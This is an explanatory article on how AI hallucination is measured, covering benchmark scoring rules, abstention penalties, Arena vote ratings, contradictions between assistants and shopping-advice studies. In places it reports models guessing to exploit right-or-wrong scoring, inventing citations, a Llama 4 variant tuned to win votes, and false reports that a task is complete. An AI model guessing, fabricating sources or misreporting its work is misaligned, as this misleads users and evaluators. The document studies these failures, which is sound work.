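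Fan and colleagues check claims more thoroughly in HalluHard. Their test has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and another model asks follow-up questions as the user. The assistant must cite a source for its factual claims. For the first three subjects, software extracts the claims, searches for each cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It marks a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for its claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but it says that answers should not change over time.

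HalluHard's hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the software could extract and check. Programming replies are instead scored as a whole, because they rarely cite sources. A programming reply fails if, for instance, it imports a software package that does not exist. The overall average therefore mixes shares of claims with shares of replies.

On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search and 60% without it. Fan and colleagues also report that models in the GPT-5 family had rates as low as about 1% without web search on LongFact, an older test that marks each claim separately. LongFact's topics are covered extensively online, whereas half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. HalluHard also counts a bad citation as a hallucination. Rates differ so much between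 tests that a rate is of little use to anyone who doesn't know which questions produced it.

### Checking a summary against its source

A tester can also give the model a document to summarize and use that document as the answer key. Maynez and colleagues did this with BBC articles. The best-known version today is a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells AI search software. Each model summarizes the same documents, and a detection model called HHEM checks every summary against its document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check.

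These rates can be very low. Ant Group's Finix S1-32B had the lowest rate on Vectara's leaderboard of 16 October 2025, at 0.6%, just ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Vectara has since switched to a new set of documents, according to a CodingFleet blog post, so older and newer rates are not comparable.

Fan and colleagues object that summary tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that adds a correct date from its own knowledge has violated the instruction to use only the document, but it has not made anything up. They are right that a summary test is a poor way to rank assistants on general truthfulness, but it is still the most relevant test for someone who pastes in a lease and wants to know its terms.

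### Why a wordy assistant can rank first or last

Vectara counts flawed summaries, while HalluHard mostly counts flawed claims, and this choice alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a terse assistant makes 15 claims per reply and a wordy one makes 27, roughly the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 if the expected answer has 10 facts. Using invented error rates, suppose 4% of the terse assistant's claims are false and 3% of the wordy one's. If errors occur independently, the chance that a reply with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate per claim. That chance is about 46% for the terse assistant and 56% for the wordy one, so the wordy assistant ranks better when claims are counted but worse when replies are.

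| | Terse | Wordy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per reply | 15 | 27 |
| Share of claims that are false | 4% | 3% |
| False claims per reply, on average | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Replies with at least one false claim | 46% | 56% |

The wordy assistant ranks higher on the share of claims that are wrong but lower on the share of replies that contain an error. In practice errors are not independent, since a model that has named the wrong drug will go on to describe it. That clustering reduces the share of flawed replies for both assistants, but nobody can work out by how much from the error rates alone.

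Which measure is more useful depends on the user. Someone who acts on everything in a reply should care how often a reply contains a falsehood, while someone who wants the extra claims may care more about the share of them that are false. A tester can publish both figures, along with the average number of claims per reply, without extra marking.

An abstention such as "I don't know" makes no claims, so it doesn't affect a per-claim error rate, but a per-reply rate counts it as a reply without errors. On short-answer tests, the way abstentions are scored can decide the ranking, and researchers disagree about how to score them.

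### Why rare facts produce errors

On 11 November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this example to introduce their explanation that pretraining makes errors about rare facts likely and most tests then reward models for guessing. They first set out this explanation in a 2025 preprint.

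The argument about rare facts applies even if every sentence in the training text is true. If someone's birthday isn't in that text, a model can only guess it, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often that will happen from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear only once, the next item drawn has roughly a one-in-five chance of being new. By this reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

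A more general result compares writing statements with judging them. Take a pool of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is below 1% because so many dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution. Pretraining pushes this gap toward zero. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore make errors at least about 20% of the time when it has to write them.

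The bound does not prove that a finished assistant must hallucinate. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, since its probabilities would look nothing like those of real text, so the bound would not apply. Training after pretraining can move a model in that direction.

Rarity does not explain every error either. Models miscount the letters in a word because they process text as tokens. They also have a reputation for inventing book and article references, although publications tend to appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. There is also evidence that models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli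 university, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Rare facts set a minimum for the errors of a pretrained model, but many of the errors users see may have other causes.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and cannot lose any. Developers use the scores to decide which version of a model to release, so a version that guesses has an advantage over one that admits doubt. Guessing is how o4-mini scored higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy in OpenAI's SimpleQA figures.

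The traditional remedy is to take off points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model has probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability p of being correct has a positive expected score only if p > L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should guess when its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1.

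No single penalty suits every question, because an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". An unsure model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The rule can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. If an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% confident.

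They tested the proposal on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using a simple check against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, then gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. Under ordinary marking, with no mention of the scoring rule, the check had the effects below. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, since the score at a penalty of 1 is the share right minus the share wrong.

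| Without check → with check | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about a third to two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

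When the researchers stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of 1, the gains ranged from 3 points for Claude to 12 for GPT-5. With no penalty, accuracy rose by one or two points. That result follows partly from the design, because for questions without a penalty the researchers replaced the abstaining version of the check with one that picks the better of two answers. They can reasonably reply that they want to encourage systems to change their behavior with the stakes.

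Stating the rule alone also had an effect. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% correct to 46% when told that wrong answers carried no penalty, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they were told the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Open rubrics are artificial, as their designers acknowledge. People who ask an assistant about a medicine rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer. The assistant has to infer the stakes from the question, and an open-rubric test does not measure whether it can. The test also has no good way to score "I would guess 1837", which is neither a flat answer nor an abstention.

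### Can an assistant abstain too much?

The main objection to rewarding abstention is that an assistant that never answers is never wrong, but is useless. Majithia and colleagues make this point about government services, where people whose questions go unanswered have to find the information themselves. Some of them presumably give up and miss a benefit they were entitled to.

The AA-Omniscience results show that the concern is real. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, while much larger models led on accuracy and net score. On version 1.1, the little-known LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so LFM3-1.7B answered at most 8% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy, answered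 about 12% wrongly. A ranking by wrong answers alone would also put LFM3-1.7B ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

An assistant that always abstains scores zero whatever the penalty for wrong answers, so it loses to any system with a positive score. If testers also include questions with no penalty, it earns nothing on them while other systems gain points for their right answers. A penalty does favor an assistant that gives up a few right answers to avoid many wrong ones.

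In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5 lost 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones. That exchange is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 7/30, or about a quarter, as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 3 Pro had the least favorable ratio, losing 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does slightly more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Most people would surely accept either exchange for questions about tax or medicine.

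The models that Majithia and colleagues tested did not abstain too often either. When the prompt contained no sample answers, none of the 11 declined more than 1.4% of the questions about government services.

### Three assistants and 100 questions

The choice of denominator matters as much as the penalty. Suppose three assistants take the same 100-question test. A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. B gets 65 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 25. C gets 90 right and 9 wrong, and abstains on 1.

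| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 65% | 90% |
| Wrong-answer rate (share of all questions) | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of those not right | 100% | 29% | 90% |
| Score with penalty L | 70 − 30L | 65 − 10L | 90 − 9L |

C gives more right answers than B and fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. But what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate is three times as high for C as for B. C got all but ten questions right, and it answered nine of those ten wrongly. If it had correctly answered the one question it declined, it would have 91 right and 9 wrong, and its rate would rise from 90% to 100%.

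The choice between A and B does depend on the penalty for a wrong answer, L. A scores higher if there is no penalty, and B scores higher once L exceeds a quarter of a point, because A's score of 70 − 30L equals B's score of 65 − 10L when L is 0.25.

The third row measures how often an assistant gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. This is useful to developers who want to train a model to recognize the limits of its knowledge, but users can't learn from it how often to expect a false answer.

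The distinction also affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under these weights, B would earn 6.5 + 3.6 = 10.1 points and C would earn 9.0 + 0.5 = 9.5, even though C is right more often and wrong less often.

### Reading the AA-Omniscience figures

A reader can convert a published hallucination rate into a wrong-answer rate by multiplying it by the share of questions that the model did not get right:

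wrong-answer rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the earlier version of the test. This means it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the 32.8% of questions it did not get right, or about 24% of all questions. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. The newer model's hallucination rate was nine points higher, but it gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the net score did not change.

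According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall on the test than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. By late 2026, Claude led on accuracy, but several of its models had hallucination rates of 50% or more.

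On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it answered wrongly on 12 of the 21 questions per hundred that it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest rate, 4%.

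Press reports simplified that figure. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate in the headline. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, described it as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, as if the figure were a share of all questions. Voss also says the rate was the lowest among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. Carbon therefore failed to answer at most 55% of the questions correctly, and 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%. This means it gave wrong answers to at most about 2% of all questions, roughly half the share the article implied.

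Here Carbon has a lower hallucination rate and a lower wrong-answer rate than Fable 5.2, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The published hallucination rates are 4% for Carbon and 57% for Fable 5.2, which differ by a factor of about 14. Carbon's wrong-answer rate is at most 2.3%, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2, so these differ by a factor of at least five, and the exact factor depends on Carbon's accuracy. Carbon also left many more questions without a full answer. Three settings of Fable 5.2 took the top places for accuracy, so Carbon's accuracy was no higher than 77%, and it declined or only partly answered between 22% and 53% of the questions.

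Fable 5.2 is therefore the better model on this test for someone who thinks a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good, while Carbon is better for someone who thinks wrong answers do much more harm than that. Even if Carbon's accuracy were only 45%, it would overtake Fable 5.2 at a penalty of about 4, and if its accuracy were higher, a smaller penalty would be enough.

OpenAI also published a hallucination rate of 4.2% that autumn, for GPT-6 Astra, but it came from an internal test unrelated to AA-Omniscience. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the figure through archived copies of the announcement. It was 4.2% on the afternoon of 3 September, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again the next day. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes, and said that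 most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and settings. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the technical documentation for GPT-6 Astra did not give the number of questions in the test. Without the number of questions, the accuracy and the rule for abstentions, nobody outside the company can convert OpenAI's 4.2% into a figure comparable with Google's.

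## Comparing answers without an answer key: reader votes and contradictions between assistants

Most of what people ask an assistant has no short, settled answer that a tester could put in a key. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with models that search the web, and only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations and analysis. Testers can compare replies to such questions without a key by asking people which of two replies they prefer, or by looking for replies that contradict each other.

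### From a vote to a rating

The best-known voting site is Arena, which university researchers started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question and sees replies from two models, labeled A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both replies. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names are revealed do not affect the rankings. Hiding the names helps prevent voters from favoring a brand, a protection people lack when they compare two apps on their own phones.

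A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a strength ξ and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ξB − ξA)).

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% of its votes against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases, so each gap in strength is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. This puts A 0.81 ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if no visitor has seen that pair. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A is 70 points ahead of B and 141 ahead of C.

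The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged. Nobody can therefore convert a score into a wrong-answer rate, and two models that invented half their facts could share first place if the others were worse.

### The case for votes

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that fixed tests can leak into training data, whereas visitors to their site bring new questions every day. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. Software sorted the prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the total. The voter is also the person who asked the question, and as Miroyan and colleagues note, nobody else knows exactly what that person wanted.

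There is some evidence that votes respond to accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues put a model without web search into Search Arena, the part of the site for models with search, and voters liked it less than its rivals. When they put a model with search into the general arena, it did better than usual on requests for facts. Search supplies current facts, so we would expect both results if voters noticed substance. But replies based on search also contain links, which voters like even when the links are irrelevant.

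To test their voters more directly, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of the same matchups without seeing the models' names. The students also checked the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per matchup. The site's voters agreed with the students 73–83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

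These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because every matchup in the sample set GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, against a much weaker one. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76–81% of the time, and the students 83–89%. With ties left out, a voter and a student who favored it at those rates would agree on 67–75% of matchups even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The test shows that voters in early 2024 could recognize a much better model, but it is poor evidence that they can tell which of two good replies contains a mistake.

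### What voters reward

Length has a strong effect on votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured it by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula, a method they call style control:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ξA − ξB + γz)).

Here z is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ measures how closely votes follow that difference. For length, z is the difference in token count divided by the total for both replies. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the replies have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The researchers did the same for headings, bold type and lists, and found that length mattered far more than any of these.

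In the 2024 rankings, style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis only finds correlations. If a reply is long because it explains its reasoning, for example, style control removes some real quality along with the padding.

Arena later studied how votes vary with tone by having a model classify replies from the Grok 3 generation of models on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, although better models may have been more cheerful. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. "Neutral" here means calm and factual, so a false statement made confidently would count as neutral. The study therefore measured enthusiasm and can't show whether an assertive tone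 misleads voters.

Voters may also forgive errors more readily than bad presentation. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy and other qualities separately improved language models' judgments, especially on factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to crowd workers' judgments.

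Citations are the most worrying case because readers treat them as a sign that someone checked the facts. Between March and May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues gathered about 12,000 votes on 13 models with web search. They added features of the replies to the Bradley-Terry formula, as style control does. A coefficient above zero means replies with more of a feature won more often.

| Feature of the reply | Coefficient |
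|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Length, on requests for facts only | 0.156 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 |

Links that did not support their claims were associated with almost as large a gain in votes as links that did. The two figures are correlations, and they are approximate because a language model checked the links, comparing claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. A claim with an irrelevant link may still be true, like the sentence about Lake Orrin in the Harrowick example. But the result suggests that few voters opened the links, and that an assistant could gain votes by adding more links without becoming more accurate. Voters also tended to prefer replies that did not cite Wikipedia, possibly because its articles are long and often out of date for questions about current events.

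Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning reply had invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge's disagreement rate is much higher than the 17–27% in the Berkeley test, perhaps partly because recent models are closer in quality, which leaves more room for disagreement. Surge also competes with free voting sites, so its count needs independent confirmation.

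Even voters who catch every error could rank assistants in the wrong order, because errors don't decide most votes. Suppose assistant A is wrong on 5% of questions and B on 10%, and their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is wrong on 14% of questions, and on those, voters always choose the correct reply. On the other 86%, where both replies are right or both are wrong, voters choose by style and prefer B 60% of the time. B then wins 56% of all votes, a lead of about 43 rating points, despite making twice as many errors. If voters catch only half of the errors and choose by style when they miss one, B wins 58%. Style control would narrow B's lead if the preference came from length or formatting, but not if it came from something the formula leaves out, such as charm.

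### Choosing the best of many versions

A company that knows what voters like can also build a model to suit them. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version for human preference. According to Surge AI, the customized version answered the question "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Its rank fell when Arena corrected for tone and emojis.

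Companies can also enter several versions and keep the one that scores highest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena publishes scores only for released models, so the public didn't see the others. Every score contains some luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the highest of 27 scores is likely to be one of the luckier ones.

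To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the company where many of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in the summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

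The researchers are also concerned about access to the site's data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When they added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena disputes much of this. It says the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. It considers the 100-point figure meaningless because the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation. It estimates that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, which would raise its win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 51.6%, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It adds that any developer can test privately. It also says the training experiment used a fixed set of 500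 questions with a language model as judge, so the results don't show how models would score on the live site.

Arena is probably right that the effect of luck on a score shrinks as new votes come in. But the versions a company tests also differ in lasting ways, and the company can keep the one voters like most. Arena regards this as a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model. That makes sense if "best" means most liked, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know about accuracy, because voters may have preferred the chosen version for its length, links or enthusiasm. Willison also criticizes the operators' first response for skipping over the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

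Both sides have conflicts of interest. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

### How Arena works now

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions under code names and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a limit of, for example, three versions at a time, but it has done neither. Arena now labels a score "preliminary" if the votes came in before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. It has also closed the loophole that Meta used. A company that wants a score at an early release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

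Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a company choose the system prompt used to test a public model. The current text no longer mentions this. The change matters because the prompt used in the test may differ from the one in the company's own app.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes to how Arena collects and counts votes. Arena now filters out excess copies of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. It also filters out conversations where the user tries to learn the model's name, and votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into matchups, and in May it began counting the resulting votes. These votes showed two new biases. Voters favored the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the one that wrote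 the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the formula, as it does for style.

In August 2025, Arena switched its Search leaderboard, the part of the site most relevant to factual questions, to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings, which don't control for style. It had noticed that style affects votes differently on search replies and wanted to study this first. Without style control, the ratings include any advantage a model gains from longer replies, so readers choosing an assistant by these ratings need to know which formula is in use.

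Arena has also begun to measure some failures without votes. Its Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, uses records of models carrying out tasks to count problems such as false attribution and false reports that a task is complete.

### What a contradiction proves

Contradictions between assistants can reveal errors without a key and without depending on anyone's taste. If one assistant gives a phone's weight as 180 grams and another gives 210, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two assistants contradict each other on a share d of all questions. Each of those questions produced at least one wrong answer, so

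A's wrong-answer rate + B's wrong-answer rate ≥ d.

If two assistants conflict on 30% of questions, their wrong-answer rates add up to at least 30%, and the less accurate assistant is wrong at least 15% of the time. Similarly, if at least two assistants in a group of n conflict on a share d of questions, the group's average wrong-answer rate is at least d/n.

This holds only if the two replies cannot both be true. Storyboard18's *Online shoppers face confusion as ChatGPT and Google AI differ* (2025) describes a study in which AI platforms disagreed about which brands to suggest for 61.9% of shopping queries. Two assistants can recommend different blenders without either saying anything false. Prices also vary by shop and by day, and one laptop name can cover several configurations. A tester who counts contradictions therefore has to specify the configuration, shop and date as carefully as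 one who writes an answer key.

Conflicts also don't show which assistant is wrong. Suppose A and B contradict each other on 10 of 100 questions, and C contradicts each of them on 30. C looks like the least reliable of the three. But both rows of this table would produce exactly those conflicts:

| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers | C's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B make few errors, on different questions | 5 | 5 | 25 |
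| A and B make many errors, on the same questions | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the second row, A and B miss the same 30 questions and give the same false answer to 20 of them. C is right every time, but a majority vote would mark it wrong on those 20 questions.

### Why agreement proves less

Models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models both missed a question and picked a wrong option at random, they would choose the same one a third of the time. The paper found substantially more agreement. At the extreme, two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often, depending on the data, but some unrelated models also had surprisingly similar errors. More accurate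 models shared more errors than less accurate ones.

The pattern was stronger still in an October 2026 test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which model was right.

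Shared errors make agreement between assistants less reassuring, and a count of contradictions misses them. Suppose two assistants each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. In the first column below, their errors are unrelated. In the second, both are wrong on 14% of the questions (an invented figure), and they choose the same wrong option on 87% of those, as in the Colombian test.

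| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 74% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1% | 12% |
| Contradict each other | 35% | 14% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 14% |

When both assistants give the same answer, that answer is wrong 2% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second. The 14% is only a modest improvement on asking one assistant, which is wrong 20% of the time. The two assistants' error rates add up to 40% in both cases, but the contradictions show only that the total is at least 35% in the first case and at least 14% in the second. Two assistants that rarely contradict each other may be accurate, or they may have learned the same mistakes. More accurate models tend to share more errors, so contradictions will probably become a weaker guide as assistants improve. Web search could add to the problem when two assistants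 read the same outdated page.

Contradictions are still useful for deciding what to check. When two assistants give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the question adds equally to both error counts. The difference between their wrong-answer rates therefore depends only on the questions they answer differently. In the shared-errors example, a tester with 1,000 questions could find out which assistant makes fewer errors, and by how many, by checking only the roughly 138 on which they disagree. If the assistants can abstain, the tester also has to check the questions that only one of them answered. To estimate how often either assistant is wrong overall, the tester would also have to check some of the answers they agree on.

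### "Wrong 86% of the time"

In September 2026 Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, published a study of contradictions in shopping advice. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), Product.ai asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen, five times each. The company reported 8,794 replies. It found a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction over an easily checked detail, on 86% of the questions. The share was 75% for straightforward factual questions and 97% for questions comparing two products.

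The study found conflicts among the assistants' replies on 86% of questions. Cawley (2026) reported it for the website Tech.co under the headline "AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time", which the study does not show, because a single wrong assistant is enough to cause a conflict. If exactly one of the four assistants was wrong on each of those questions, meaning its reply had at least one false detail, the average wrong-answer rate was 86% ÷ 4, or 21.5%. This minimum falls to 86% ÷ 8, or about 11%, if the free and paid versions count as eight separate systems.

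If a "repeatable" conflict had to appear in only three of the five runs, the minimum would be lower still, with the eight versions wrong in as few as 6.5% of their replies. The true rate is probably higher than these minimums, which assume that no two systems ever err on the same question, and the conflict rate alone sets no upper limit on it. If each system's errors fell on questions at random, a conflict rate of 86% would correspond to wrong-answer rates of about 22% for eight systems or 39% for four.

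Cawley also quotes a broader definition of conflict that includes presenting outdated products as current. An assistant can make that mistake without contradicting another assistant, but at least one reply is still wrong, so the calculation doesn't change.

Product.ai's other results are more informative because it compared some replies with outside evidence. It was able to verify 913 prices and found that 85% of them matched the current listing. The assistants in the "wrong 86% of the time" study therefore got most of those prices right. Their mistakes were large, though, with half of the wrong prices off by $300 or more. The company also reported how often each version made a "costly" error:

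| | Free version | Paid version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 56% | 54% |
| Claude | 44% | 21% |
| ChatGPT | not reported | 17% |
| Perplexity | not reported | 14% |

These figures would interest a shopper choosing between assistants, but neither article explains what counted as a costly error or whether the percentages are shares of questions or of replies. If they are shares of the 220 questions, Perplexity's lead over ChatGPT is about seven questions. The gap between Claude's free and paid versions is much larger, so a result for "Claude" means little unless the tester names the plan.

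Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it has a commercial reason to make assistants look unreliable. Its figures may still be right, but this motive is a good reason to check the questions and the marking before relying on them. Cawley links to the company's own report, which is more accurately labelled "AI shopping divergence study".

Dakota Nunley, Product.ai's head of search product, advises shoppers to confirm an assistant's answer by asking several others or visiting the manufacturer's website. The website is the better check, because several assistants may repeat the same outdated price.

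## Expert audits of the assistants the public uses

An expert audit can show which statements in a reply are false, which neither a vote nor a contradiction does. People who know a subject put realistic questions to the assistants, read each reply in full, open its links and mark it against set criteria. The work is slow, and in one of the largest audits so far, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists could need several hours to work through a single reply. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the audit with the BBC.

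### Faults that short-answer tests miss

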